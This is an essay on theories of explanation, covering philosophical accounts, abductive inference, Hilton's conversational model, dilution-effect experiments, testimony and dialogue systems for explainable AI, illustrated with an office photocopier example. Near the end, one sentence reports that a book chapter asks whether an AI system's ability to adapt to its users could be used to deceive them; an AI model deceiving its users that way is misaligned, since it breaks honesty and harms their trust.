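# Explanation as a Social Process and as Abductive Inference

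## What does it mean to explain something, and who takes part?

Explanation is the practice of making a fact understandable, usually by saying what caused it, how it works or what it is for. The word also refers to the resulting statement. Philosophers have asked since Aristotle what an explanation must contain. Psychologists have studied for several decades how people produce explanations and which ones they prefer. Computer scientists took up the subject when users wanted to know why a program had given a particular answer.

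In ordinary speech, "to explain" covers two activities. A teacher who understands photosynthesis explains it to pupils who don't, and she succeeds if they understand it afterwards. A doctor explains a set of symptoms by working out which disease would produce them, and she can do that alone. A theory of explanation based on the teacher therefore requires at least two people, while one based on the doctor requires only one person and a puzzling fact.

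### Arlene, Bob and the photocopier

An office example from *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) can introduce most of the vocabulary. Arlene explains to Bob how the office photocopier works. Neither is an expert, but she has used this machine many times and he is new. Bob knows roughly what photocopiers do but doesn't know the peculiarities of this one, so he asks how to make two-sided copies from one-sided originals, and Arlene tells him the steps.

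Arlene is the explainer and Bob is the explainee. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, uses both terms. The explanandum is the fact to be explained, here that the machine can turn one-sided originals into two-sided copies. The explanans is what the explainer offers to explain it, here the sequence of steps.

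Bob's question is a how-question, but most of the literature is about why-questions. To extend Walton's story, suppose that Bob finds the machine printing on only one side the next morning and asks Arlene why. The explanandum is now a particular event, and the explanans might be that someone changed the default setting overnight.

Bob can see the one-sided pages in the tray, so nobody has to persuade him that the fault is real. Walton distinguishes explaining from arguing on this basis. An explanation helps a person understand something she already believes, whereas an argument gives her reasons to believe something she doubts. In his example, someone who says that cows can digest grass because they have a long gut full of the right enzymes is not trying to prove that cows digest grass, since the listener already accepts that they do. The wording does not reliably show whether a passage is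 an explanation or an argument, because "thus" and "therefore" appear in both, and Walton concedes that some passages could be read either way.

### Why-questions and foils

In Miller's summary, the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger held that a why-question is a yes-or-no question with "why" added, and that the asker assumes the answer to the yes-or-no question is yes. That assumption is the question's presupposition and also the explanandum. If it is false, the right response is to reject the question. For example, if the copier is working normally and Bob has picked up a colleague's pages, there is nothing to explain, and Arlene should tell him so.

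This analysis leaves something out, as Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, showed with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" (He credited the point to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson had circulated in 1974.) A speaker can stress different words:

- Why did *Adam* eat the apple? The speaker wants to know why it was Adam who ate it and not somebody else.
- Why did Adam eat the *apple*? Now the puzzle is why he took the apple when there was other fruit in the garden.
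- Why did Adam *eat* the apple? He could, for instance, have handed it back to Eve untouched.

The questions share a presupposition, but a good answer to one can be useless as an answer to another. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer when the stress falls on "eat", but not when it falls on "apple", since a hungry man could have eaten any fruit within reach.

A full why-question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. Van Fraassen calls the whole set of alternatives the contrast class. Speakers seldom state Q. Listeners infer it from which words are stressed, from the conversation so far, or from what the asker probably expected, since people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them.

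David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, gave a rule for explaining why one thing (the fact) happened rather than another (the foil): cite something in the history of the fact that would have been missing from the history of the foil. Asked why he went to Melbourne in 1979 and not to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he could cite an invitation from Monash University. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the trip, but it would have helped cause a trip to any of the other cities too, so it does not answer the question.

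Changing the foil can leave a question without an answer. In van Fraassen's example, a mother asks why her eldest son, out of all her sons, has paresis, a disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Suppose everyone at the son's country club has the same medical history, and someone asks why he, out of all the members, has paresis. The explanandum is the same, but the earlier answer no longer works and there is no other.

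Foils are easy to confuse with counterfactuals. The foil here is the two-sided copies, the outcome that Bob expected and did not get. Miller uses "counterfactual" only for an imagined situation in which the cause is absent. Philosophers use such situations to test for causes. To check whether the changed setting caused the one-sided copies, for example, Arlene imagines that nobody touched the setting and considers what the machine would have done.

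Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Most of the writers in Miller's survey think it does, even when people leave the foil unsaid. Van Bouwel and Weber, also cited there, think people ask some why-questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that a good answer to these traces an unbroken causal chain. Lewis also accepted why-questions without a foil, partly because of chance. If a process is truly random, the same history could have led to either outcome, so "why this rather than that?" has no positive answer. "Why this?" can still have one, because even a chance event has causes.

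### The statement and the activity

The noun "explanation" can refer to something that happens or to something that people know. Lewis quotes Bromberger's test for telling these apart. It makes sense to ask who gave the first kind of explanation, how long it took and whether anything interrupted it. For the second kind, it makes sense to ask only whether anyone knows it, who thought of it first, or how complicated it is. Arlene might take two minutes to explain something to Bob, with a phone call in the middle. Her telling him is a process. The statement she makes, that someone changed the default setting, is a product and has no duration or interruptions. A product can exist without any telling. Lewis points out that a piece of explanatory information may never pass from one person to another, and might even be too long to put into words.

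Miller keeps the idea of explanation as a product and argues that two processes produce it, one cognitive and one social. He draws on psychology as much as on philosophy. This is less common than it sounds, because philosophers have been reluctant to build psychological findings into their theories, according to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025).

In the cognitive process, one person infers possible causes of the explanandum and then selects a few of them as the explanation. This kind of inference is abduction, which Charles Peirce distinguished from deduction and induction. Social scientists call identifying causes "attribution", and Miller insists that it is only part of explaining. In the social process, an explainer transfers knowledge to an explainee, generally through an interaction. The usual goal is to give the explainee enough information to understand the causes,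 but Miller allows for other goals, such as persuading someone or assigning blame.

Arlene may well go through both processes. When Bob reports the fault, she doesn't know the cause. She considers a changed setting and a broken part, checks the menu, and settles on the setting. She can do this without Bob. Afterwards she tells him the cause, skipping what he already knows, and answers when he asks how to change the setting back.

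Selection matters because everything has so many causes. Lewis's example is a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, and those have causes, perhaps without end. He called the whole branching structure the causal history of the crash. Lewis saw no real conflict between one person who says the tyre was the cause and another who says it was the drink, because the history includes both and the two people care about different parts of it.

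Van Fraassen thought the conflict went deeper. In a case he took from Norwood Russell Hanson, a civic planner traces a fatal accident to the tall shrubbery at a bend, and a carriage-builder traces it to the brakes. The planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines the road without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and imagines better brakes. Nobody can do both at once, so the two answers do not simply combine into a fuller one. Still, van Fraassen and Lewis agree that the choice among causes depends on who is asking and why, but the set of causes to choose from does not.

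### Two definitions, and an older one without people

Lewis's main thesis is that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". In his account, someone who has this information tries to convey it to someone else, who normally seems not to have it yet. Exam answers are an exception, because the examiner already knows the information. John and Susan Josephson define an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility", as quoted by Miller. Their book *Abductive Inference* (1994) reports work at an artificial intelligence laboratory at Ohio State University.

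Lewis's act of explaining and the assignment of causal responsibility both concern causes, but they differ in who takes part. In Lewis's act, someone who already has the information gives it to someone else. Assigning causal responsibility needs no receiver, and the person doing it may start with no idea of the cause. *Review of "Abductive Inference"* (Legg, 1996) identifies medical diagnosis as a prime example in the Josephsons' book. A doctor whose patient has an enlarged liver frames hypotheses, such as a tumour, from which the enlargement would follow as a matter of course. Once she settles on one, she has assigned responsibility, even before she tells the patient.

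Lewis allowed that a person can explain something alone. He wrote that Sherlock Holmes has explained the clues when he has solved the crime to his own satisfaction, even if he keeps the solution to himself, because he has provided himself with the information. Lewis even allowed that a theory can explain an event by implying something about its causes, whether or not anyone draws the inference. He doubted only that Holmes's private solution should be called "an explanation". The two definitions therefore overlap more than they first seem to, and anyone who wants to keep them separate has to decide how to classify Holmes's case.

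The model of explanation that long dominated the philosophy of science includes neither an explainer nor an audience. In its basic form, set out in Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), explaining an event means deducing that it happened from general laws and particular facts. For example, one can explain why a lump of butter melted by using the heat of the frying pan and the laws about when butter melts to deduce that it would. The model leaves people out because Hempel was studying the logical structure of explanations, much as a logician studies the structure of proofs. He treated the question of whether anyone finds an explanation comprehensible as one of psychology or pragmatics.

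### Three views of what Arlene did

Theories that bring the audience back belong to the social account, which treats explaining as something one party does with or for another. This account has two versions, and the copier example shows how they differ.

In the transfer version, explaining means passing knowledge or understanding from an explainer who has it to an explainee who lacks it. Arlene knows that someone changed the setting. Once she tells Bob, perhaps in a single sentence, and he takes it in, she has explained the one-sided copies.

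In the interaction version, explaining is a continuing exchange in which both parties shape what they explain and what they come to understand. Bob might reply that he had already noticed the setting, and wants to know why it changed overnight when nobody was in the office. This is a new explanandum, which neither of them had in mind when the conversation began, and Arlene may have to think again. Walton's own theory treats explanation as a sequence of moves in a dialogue, and follow-up questions like Bob's are a regular part of that sequence.

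On the abductive account, the explaining happens earlier, in the minutes Arlene spends alone with the machine. To explain is to find a hypothesis about the cause and select it over its rivals, which Gilbert Harman named inference to the best explanation. A hypothesis is better if it is simpler, meaning here that it assumes fewer causes, and if it has a higher prior probability, meaning that it was more probable before anyone noticed the fault. A changed setting is a simpler hypothesis than a worn roller combined with a software error, and most likely has a higher prior probability too. When Arlene then tells Bob, she is reporting an explanation she already has.

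## How does an explanation pass knowledge to someone who lacks it?

In the transfer version of the social account, Arlene passes on to Bob what she has found out about the copier. She first estimates how much of it he already knows, then selects what would answer his question and puts it into words he can follow.

Walton gives a good deal of weight to Arlene's estimate of what will puzzle Bob. He thinks she can make it because they share enough everyday knowledge for her to simulate his thinking. He compares this with expert systems, programs that answer questions from a store of specialist knowledge. Such a program can fairly easily produce a "trace", the list of inferences that led to its answer, but a trace may be of little use to someone without the specialist knowledge. A "deep" explanation takes into account what the user knows and doesn't know. Walton thinks this kind is harder to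 model and closest to what people generally want from an explanation.

### Diagnosing the cause, then presenting it

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that "to explain" is a three-place verb because someone explains something to someone. "To perceive" has only two places, since a person can perceive something alone. Hilton concluded that causal explanation is a form of conversation and is subject to its rules.

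The grammar is weak evidence by itself, because people also say that a changed setting explains the one-sided pages, without mentioning a listener. Lewis's Sherlock Holmes, who keeps his solution to himself, is also awkward for Hilton, unless Holmes counts as his own listener. The better reason to take the model seriously is that it predicts which answers people will give and which they will like.

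In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) separated diagnosing a cause from presenting it to someone, and illustrated the two stages with newspaper reports on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after its launch in 1986. Diagnosis is abduction, which people can do without a listener. They look for the account that is most probably true. They may begin with something vague, such as weak seals, then add causal links and compare the result with rival accounts.

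When people present an explanation, they fit the finished account to the question asked. Someone who asks about the shuttle's design should hear about the faulty seals, while someone who asks about the decision to launch should hear about the cold weather. Both answers come from the same account and are equally likely to be true.

### Four maxims and one explanation

For the presentation stage, Hilton borrowed four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought people follow them in cooperative conversation. Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why Challenger was lost and hears, "Because they launched it in cold weather."

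- Quality: speakers should say what is true, or at least likely to be. The weather was indeed cold, but the listener also takes on an implied story about how the cold did the damage, and that has to be true as well. Investigators at one point considered whether the lift-off blast had blown ice onto the shuttle and punctured its skin. A speaker who had that story in mind would be giving a false explanation, even though the weather was cold.
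- Quantity: speakers should be as informative as the listener needs. If the listener already knows about the cold, it would be better to mention how badly the seals performed in it.
- Relation: speakers should be relevant. Cold weather seems to have nothing to do with an explosion until the listener learns that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that rubber stiffens in the cold.
- Manner: speakers should be clear. "The O-rings failed" is no help to someone who doesn't know that O-rings are the rubber seals.

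The maxims can conflict. "Something about the booster rocket" is more likely to be true than any version with more detail, because each added detail could be wrong. The *New York Times* nevertheless spent considerable time making its explanation more precise, so its reporters evidently wanted more from an explanation than a high probability of being true.

Hilton also ran experiments to separate an explanation's truth from its relevance. In one story, a watch breaks when a hammer hits it. After participants learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated "because the hammer hit it" as less informative, less relevant and less good as an explanation, but they believed it as much as before. In another story, a man blames his lung cancer on the factory where he works. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, their belief in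 the explanation fell along with their other ratings. Smoking is another possible cause of the cancer, while the routine test only makes the hammer blow too ordinary to be worth mentioning.

The watch result doesn't show that people had a listener in mind. Cheng and Novick (1991) distinguish the conversational approach from a covariation approach, in which people call a condition the cause if it varies with the effect across a "focal set", the events the context makes relevant. In a factory test, every watch takes a blow and only a few break, so breaking varies with flaws in the glass and not with the blow. A person could work that out without considering a listener. A sharper test of the conversational model would keep the event and the evidence the same and change only the listener.

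### Do speakers fit their explanations to the listener?

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993) ran a test of this kind in *Attribution in conversational context*. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The report described George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner, who was really a researcher playing a part. Depending on the condition, participants believed that the partner already knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither.

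Participants tended to name the causal factor that their partner didn't know about. A second experiment replicated this and showed that speakers changed their explanation of the same event for partners who knew different things. The researchers also looked at self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to the people around one. High self-monitors tailored their explanations no more than others did, and if anything less, although earlier work suggested they would do so more.

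A defender of focal sets could argue that the partner's knowledge changes the set, and this may be right. If the partner already knows what George is like, the natural comparison is between this fight and the rest of George's life. The speaker then has to know what the partner knows to find the set, so the theory still has to account for the partner's knowledge.

Speakers adjust their explanations to a listener's attitudes as well as to what the listener knows. *Communication context, explanation, and social judgment* (Todorov, Lalljee and Hirst, 2000) reports two experiments in which participants explained a boy's violent behaviour either to a disciplinarian or to someone permissive, and their explanations varied with the listener's attitude. Since a strict listener and a lenient one might lack the same facts, a theory in which speakers only fill gaps in knowledge would be incomplete.

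Slugoski's participants also had an advantage over Arlene, because the researchers told them what their partner knew. People seem to be much worse at estimating this for themselves. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of famous songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs.

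A tapper hears the melody in her head and finds it hard to imagine the taps without it. An expert who skips a step because it seems obvious may be making the same mistake. Newton's effect is probably smaller in ordinary explanations, because tapping removes nearly everything that would identify a song. But the experiment shows that speakers can be confident they have been understood when they have given the listener almost no information.

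### The cost of irrelevant details

One response to this risk is to say more, but that has a drawback too if what psychologists call the dilution effect extends to explanations. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student named Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned, for example, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and described himself as cheerful. In a pretest, at least 80 per cent of people had judged each of these details worthless for predicting grades.

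The experimenters told participants that the average grade was about 3.0. Participants given only the study hours predicted grades 0.58 points from this average. Adding the irrelevant details reduced the distance to 0.32. Among participants who expected an interview afterwards about how they had formed their impressions, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11. They seem to have tried hard to find a use for every detail. One decided that Robert was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for longer than two months, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

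Grice's maxims may explain this. If listeners assume that a speaker mentions only what is relevant, they will look for relevance in everything the speaker mentions. In a later experiment, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the details had been chosen at random from what was known about the person, and the dilution effect disappeared. Igou and Bless, in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), also found no dilution when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied.

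Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found at most weak support for this interpretation. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), defended the original conclusion and criticised Kemmelmeier's own explanation, which was based on people's motives.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep the experimenter from seeming to be the source of the information. Their 185 participants read about a trial in Paris and rated how likely it was that the defendant had assaulted the victim, on a scale reported as 0 to 100. A witness who reported the defendant's threats raised the average rating by about 7 points. When a second witness added that the defendant took long strides and liked bright clothes, the average fell by about 1 point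 instead. Among participants who read the same information with no named witness, the average rose by about 9 points without the irrelevant details and 5 with them.

This counts against a purely conversational explanation, though not decisively. Jurors could reasonably assume that a witness who talks about clothes was called for a reason. The witness who described the clothes was also unreliable, so some of the drop may reflect distrust. In a second study, 100 people estimated how a jury would react. The irrelevant details weakened the case when the unreliable witness gave them and the reliable witness testified about the threats, but not when the witnesses swapped testimonies.

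The dilution effect can also be explained without reference to conversation. A student who studies 3 hours a week fits the stereotype of someone with poor grades, and each extra detail can make him fit it less well. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that the effect depends on how typical the added details are. *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports four studies with 2,535 participants, who judged both good and bad people less extremely after reading irrelevant details about them. The researchers had predicted this result from how well a person fits a stereotype.

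All these experiments measured predictions or judgements about people, so applying them to explanations means extrapolating. Still, they give Arlene some reason to leave out irrelevant details, whichever theory is right. Dilution is weaker evidence that listeners rely on Grice's maxims than the George experiments are that speakers do.

### Can understanding be passed on, or only facts?

Suppose Arlene has estimated and selected well, and Bob now knows that someone changed the setting. He could repeat her sentence without knowing how the setting affects the pages. In that case she has passed on a fact, but it isn't clear that she has passed on any understanding.

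Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling people things in general, not only in court. Nobody in this debate doubts that testimony can pass on facts, such as when a meeting starts. Gaszczyk's *Helping others to understand* (2023) reports that the consensus until recently was that testimony cannot produce understanding. Linda Zagzebski argued that understanding involves grasping how pieces of information fit together, and that one person can't do this for another, so testimony can only prepare the listener to do it.

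Alison Hills, writing about moral testimony in 2009, argued that someone who understands why a thing is so can explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusion in a new but similar case. Taking an expert's word for the reason doesn't guarantee either ability. By this standard, Bob understands why the pages were one-sided if he thinks of checking the settings when the copier starts printing everything too dark.

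Stephen Grimm replies with a simple example. A colleague asks why you are late, you say "Traffic", and now she understands. This seems to take no more effort than telling her when the meeting starts. Kenneth Boyd adds that how hard something is to understand depends on the audience. A physicist grasps the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment easily, and a philosopher with the right background could learn it from a teacher's testimony.

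The "Traffic" example shows that a single word of testimony can be enough to produce understanding, but not that the understanding passed from speaker to listener. The colleague already knows what traffic jams are and how they affect journeys, and she makes the connection so quickly that nobody notices. Zagzebski could accept this and say that the word supplied one missing fact. To some extent the two sides are describing the same event, but they disagree about whether such a small contribution from the listener still means that the understanding didn't come from the speaker.

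The word "transfer" is harder to defend when a teacher lacks the understanding her students gain. In an example Gaszczyk adapts from Jennifer Lackey, Stella is an expert on the theory of evolution but, as a creationist, believes it is false. She teaches it accurately anyway because she thinks that is her duty, and her biology students come to understand evolution. Gaszczyk thinks Stella understands the theory but not evolution itself, since she doesn't believe that it happened. If so, she can't have transferred an understanding of evolution to her students, because she didn't have one.

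The word "transfer" therefore suits facts better than it suits understanding. An explainer can choose a fact that fits what the listener already knows and pass it on without distractions, but the listener still has to connect it to that knowledge. The explainer could check whether this has happened through questions and replies.

### Must an explanation be true?

What an explainer ought to do is a separate question from what happens in the listener's head. Gaszczyk treats explaining as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like promising or asserting, and asks which norm governs it. A speaker can break the norm and still be explaining, just as a player who breaks a rule is still playing the game.

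Gaszczyk compares three norms for explaining. John Turri's view implies that speakers should explain something only if they understand it themselves. On a simplified version of Peter Achinstein's view, they should explain it only if they intend to make the audience understand it. Both philosophers take understanding to be factive, meaning that nobody can understand a thing through falsehoods. Gaszczyk's own norm is that speakers should explain something only if what they say puts the audience in a position to understand it, and he denies that this understanding has to be factive.

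His norm doesn't require the audience to learn anything, so a teacher can satisfy it even if all the pupils are secretly wearing headphones. Telling someone to watch a talk about evolution isn't an explanation, because it only shows them where to find one.

The norms lead to different verdicts on three teachers. Jane is an expert who accepts evolution and teaches it to university students. Stella gives the same lessons without believing them. Bill tells his primary school pupils that humans descended from apes. He knows this is false, since humans and great apes share a common ancestor, but he thinks the pupils will understand the simpler version better.

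| Teacher | Turri's norm | Achinstein's norm | Gaszczyk's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Stella | broken | satisfied | satisfied |
| Bill | broken | broken | satisfied |

If truth doesn't settle whether Bill's lesson is a proper explanation, some other test has to rule out bad explanations, such as a creationist account of how species arose. Gaszczyk requires an explanation to be grounded in facts, and he borrows a test from Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers. A theory passes if it is effective, for example by leading to correct predictions, practical applications or better science. Newton's theory of gravity passes, although physicists no longer believe in the gravitational force it describes. Bill's version passes to a degree, because it is right that humans and apes are closely related. "Humans descended from frogs" would do worse, and a creationist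 account gives no understanding of evolution.

Those who think understanding must be factive have a good reply. Apes are better than frogs in this comparison because it is true that humans and apes are close relatives. Perhaps the pupils' understanding consists of that truth and others like it, and the false sentence only helped them get there. On this view Bill can still be a good teacher, but his pupils understand evolution despite the false part of what they believe about it. This seems at least as plausible as saying that the understanding itself is false, and the classroom cases don't decide between the two.

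Gaszczyk's argument also concerns only understanding a subject, such as evolution or the structure of the atom. He notes that philosophers generally regard understanding *why* something happened as factive. If Arlene tells Bob that a worn roller caused the one-sided pages when someone had in fact changed the setting, Bob misunderstands the fault rather than partly understanding it.

Monica, another of Gaszczyk's examples, teaches primary-school pupils the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons travel around the nucleus in circular orbits. She knows that electrons don't do this, so by Grice's maxim of quality she should not say it, and Gaszczyk accepts that one can call her insincere. Still, most people wouldn't simply call her a liar. Gaszczyk and Krogulska gave participants stories about false explanations that differed only in the speaker's intention, and they were much readier to call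 the speaker a liar when the aim was to deceive than when it was to teach.

Under Gaszczyk's norm, Monica's lesson is proper because of who is listening. The same lesson might fall short for physics students who could follow a better model. A fully accurate lecture on quantum mechanics would be improper in her classroom because the pupils wouldn't understand it. Her choice of falsehood also matters. Circular orbits are a useful simplification if they let pupils reason correctly about atoms at their level and don't hinder later learning. Gaszczyk cites physics teaching research by McKagan and colleagues as evidence that learning the Bohr model first may help students with more accurate models.

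Gaszczyk thinks that if Monica told the pupils the model is false, she could confuse them and make them less willing to learn it. He may be right about constant reminders, but his argument is weaker against one brief remark that scientists have a better model, which the pupils can learn when they are older. Such a remark would do little harm and would remove most of the insincerity.

However, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, concluded from online experiments on word of mouth that people who pass on a claim tend to keep the claim but drop the information about how reliable it is. A pupil who explains atoms to a younger brother will probably mention the orbits and forget the warning.

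## What do questions and replies add to a single statement?

A speaker who follows Hilton's advice and fits her answer to the question can still misjudge what the listener needs. If the listener can reply, he can at least tell her that the answer has failed, even if he can't say where. Walton cites EDGE, Alison Cawsey's program that explains things through dialogue and has a "what?" button for users who are lost. When a user presses it, the program guesses what went wrong and tries to repair it. Walton concludes that an explanation dialogue should give the explainee a way to show that he doesn't understand, and give the explainer strategies for dealing with this.

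### Walton's dialogue system

Walton listed the conditions for a successful explanation. The explainer and explainee cooperate, and the explainee asks about something they both accept as true. The explainer understands it better than he does and has some idea of how he sees it. She offers a chain of reasoning that ends in the fact he asked about. He has to understand every premise and step, and come to understand what he didn't before. If only some of these conditions are met, she has attempted an explanation but hasn't succeeded.

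Walton expected the objection that "understanding" is too subjective to base a definition on, so he modeled it on commitment, meaning what a person has publicly accepted. Someone who orders a hamburger in a diner commits to paying for it, whatever he privately believes. Because commitments are public, both parties can keep track of them as they talk.

In 2011 Walton set out a dialogue system with an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage. The explainer states a fact, and the explainee asks her to explain it. She either offers an explanation or admits she has none. The explainee can then say he understands, or ask again. To check whether he understands, the parties can shift to an examination, in which he has to answer new questions.

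The system must also distinguish explaining from arguing, because "Why?" can be a request for either. In *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, Bex and Walton (2011) turn Walton's earlier distinction into rules about commitments. A speaker may argue only for a claim the other person has not accepted, and may explain only a claim that both have accepted.

Bex and Walton's idea of what the explainee gains comes from Roger Schank's work on stories. People make sense of events by fitting them to familiar scripts, such as what normally happens in a restaurant. A story in which a diner takes off his trousers and offers them to the waiter makes no sense until we learn that the waiter had spilled hot soup on his legs. An explanation repairs the story where the explainee found something odd, and the explainer learns where that is from the explainee's question.

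### A failed answer and a second attempt

In *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, Arioua and Croitoru (2015) gave Walton's system exact formal rules for who may make which move and when. Their version keeps one store of the statements the explainer has committed herself to, and another of everything the explainee has asked about but not yet understood. The explanation counts as successful if the second store is empty at the end.

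Suppose Arlene and Bob are at the copier again. Arlene remarks that this morning's copies are one-sided, and this becomes her first commitment. Bob asks why, which puts the same statement in his store. She answers that duplex is off by default. Bob has never heard the word "duplex", so he says he doesn't understand this part and asks her to explain it. This adds a second statement to his store.

Arlene says that "duplex" means two-sided copying and that someone changed the default overnight. Bob says he understands, and the statement about duplex leaves his store. But the one-sided copies still puzzle him, because he had chosen two-sided copying on the screen before he started, so he rejects her whole first explanation. The rules allow Arlene to answer his original question again, as long as her answer is different. This time she says that the machine returns to its default settings after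 a minute without use, and that Bob spent longer than that looking for his pages. He says he understands, his store is empty, and the dialogue ends.

Arlene's first answer was true, and by the end Bob understood every word of it. It failed because only Bob knew what he had pressed. In a real office he would tell her, but the formal system has no move for this. Arlene would learn only that her answer had failed and would have to guess why. Read literally, the rules also forbid Bob's request about "duplex", because it counts as a reply to his own previous move and nobody may reply to themselves. Arioua and Croitoru's example includes a request of this kind, so the conflict is probably an oversight.

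Bob might also doubt an explanation that he understands. After any attempted explanation, the parties can start arguing about one of its statements. In Arioua and Croitoru's example about why coal is black, the explainee wants proof that the earth is more than a million years old. The explainer gives two arguments, the explainee concedes, and they return to the explanation. If the explainer wins such an argument, the disputed statement is removed from the explainee's store. This is hard to reconcile with Walton's distinction between arguing and explaining, because Arlene could convince Bob that someone changed the default without helping him understand anything about it.

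Arioua and Croitoru prove that a dialogue without such shifts must end if the explainer has a finite number of explanations for each thing she might have to explain, and each explanation has a finite number of parts. The proof also relies on rules against repeating a reply or taking back a claim to have understood. The dialogue can still be long, because the maximum number of moves grows exponentially with the length of the longest chain of explanations.

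Under another rule, the explainer can't use a statement that is still in the explainee's store. Without this rule, she could endlessly explain one thing by a second and the second by the first. But the rule also excludes some good explanations. Bex and Walton describe a diabetic whose weight gain raises his insulin, which makes him eat more and gain more weight. This process is circular, so an explanation of it has to be circular too.

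### Working out together what needs explaining

In the copier dialogue, Arlene does all the explaining, and the main question stays the same. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from the view that explainer and explainee build the explanation together. Katharina Rohlfing and other researchers, mostly at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, had set out this theory, called co-construction, in 2021. They were writing about explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable, and they had three criticisms of earlier work in the field.

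Rohlfing's group said that much of that work treated an explanation as complete once it described the system accurately, whoever was listening. Some researchers considered the listener, but they tended to profile her in advance and neglect how her understanding changed during the conversation. The group also rejected the assumption that the gap in her knowledge is fixed and that someone could identify it beforehand. In their example, a program advises a jobseeker to train for an unusual combination of qualifications. She might want reasons so that she can challenge the advice, or she might want help with the next step. What she needs to understand may change as she learns more about the work.

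Co-construction depends on monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching for signs of whether the other person is following. An explainer can't observe the explainee's understanding directly, so she infers it from what he says and does. She compares this estimate with what she wants him to understand and may revise both as they talk.

Scaffolding is the help an explainer gives to bring the explainee's understanding closer to her goal. The term comes from research on how adults help children with tasks they couldn't manage alone, withdrawing the help as the child improves. Parents demonstrating an action, for example, make larger movements when the child's attention drifts. In co-construction the help goes both ways, since a puzzled question from the explainee guides the explainer's next attempt. Rohlfing's group did not specify how an explainer turns such signals into an estimate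 of understanding or how she measures its distance from her goal, which are the hard parts of building a machine that explains in this way.

In *Social Explainable AI*, Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) define the approach by three features of social interaction: patternedness, incrementality and multimodality. According to the report of the NII Shonan Meeting behind the book, interaction is incremental because each contribution can build on the one before, which is how an explainee's question can improve an explanation. It is patterned because different contexts and goals give people different roles, and multimodal because people use sight and sound as well as words. A chapter on manipulation discusses whether a system's ability to adapt to its users could be used to deceive them.

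### Does it matter whether the listener can reply?

In a 1989 experiment, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had one person tell a partner how to put a set of abstract figures in order, while a third person heard the whole conversation and tried to do the same task. The overhearers did worse than the partners, although they had heard the same words. If hearing the right words were enough, both should have done equally well. But the speaker had fitted her words to her partner, so a defender of the transfer version could say that the overhearers did worse because the message was meant for someone else.

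In a later experiment by Clark and Meredyth Krych, pairs of people built Lego models from spoken instructions. Pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. This gives some idea of how large the benefit of interaction can be, although people can follow instructions without understanding the reason for them.

In 2001, Michelene Chi and colleagues compared two ways of tutoring schoolchildren about the circulatory system. Some tutors taught as they liked, while others held back their explanations and prompted the students to say more. Both groups of students learned about the same amount. The students had a text to read, so they didn't have to work out the facts unaided. Still, if they had learned mainly from the tutors' explanations, they should have learned noticeably less without them.

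Fisher (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations*, studied how an explainee's behaviour affects the explainer. In 64 conversations, one person explained the board game Quarto to another, who was free to join in. In another 41, the explainee was one of three people trained to give only neutral signals that they were listening. The explainers covered 48.69 per cent of the possible topics with explainees who were free to join in and 36.97 per cent with the trained ones. Conversations with the trained explainees were also shorter, averaging about two and a half minutes instead of five and a half.

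The active explainees introduced 256 topics, about four per conversation, 68 per cent of them through factual questions. The explainers took up 83 per cent of them. This fits co-construction, but it also fits the transfer version, because Quarto had its rules before anyone asked about them and the explainees were mostly helping to choose among things the explainer already knew. The percentages also measure what people talked about, not what they understood. The trained explainees already knew the game, so they had nothing to learn.

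Another of Fisher's datasets does include a test of learning. In 20 pairs, one person told the other about a set of objects, half of them unfamiliar. The explainees asked 29 questions on average and later identified 80 per cent of the unfamiliar objects' names correctly. Those who asked more questions about names while the objects were in front of them remembered the names better. No other kind of question was clearly linked to memory. One correlation is weak evidence when there were six kinds of question and two conditions. People who ask more may also just be keener to learn.

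Fisher also analysed eleven hospital consultations about operations on children. Stretches where one person did most of the talking took up 73.4 per cent of the time, and the more interactive stretches tended to come towards the end. Doctors more often began the stretches with one main speaker, while patients and their families more often began the interactive ones. Long statements are therefore a normal part of explaining, even when the listener is free to interrupt and has good reason to.

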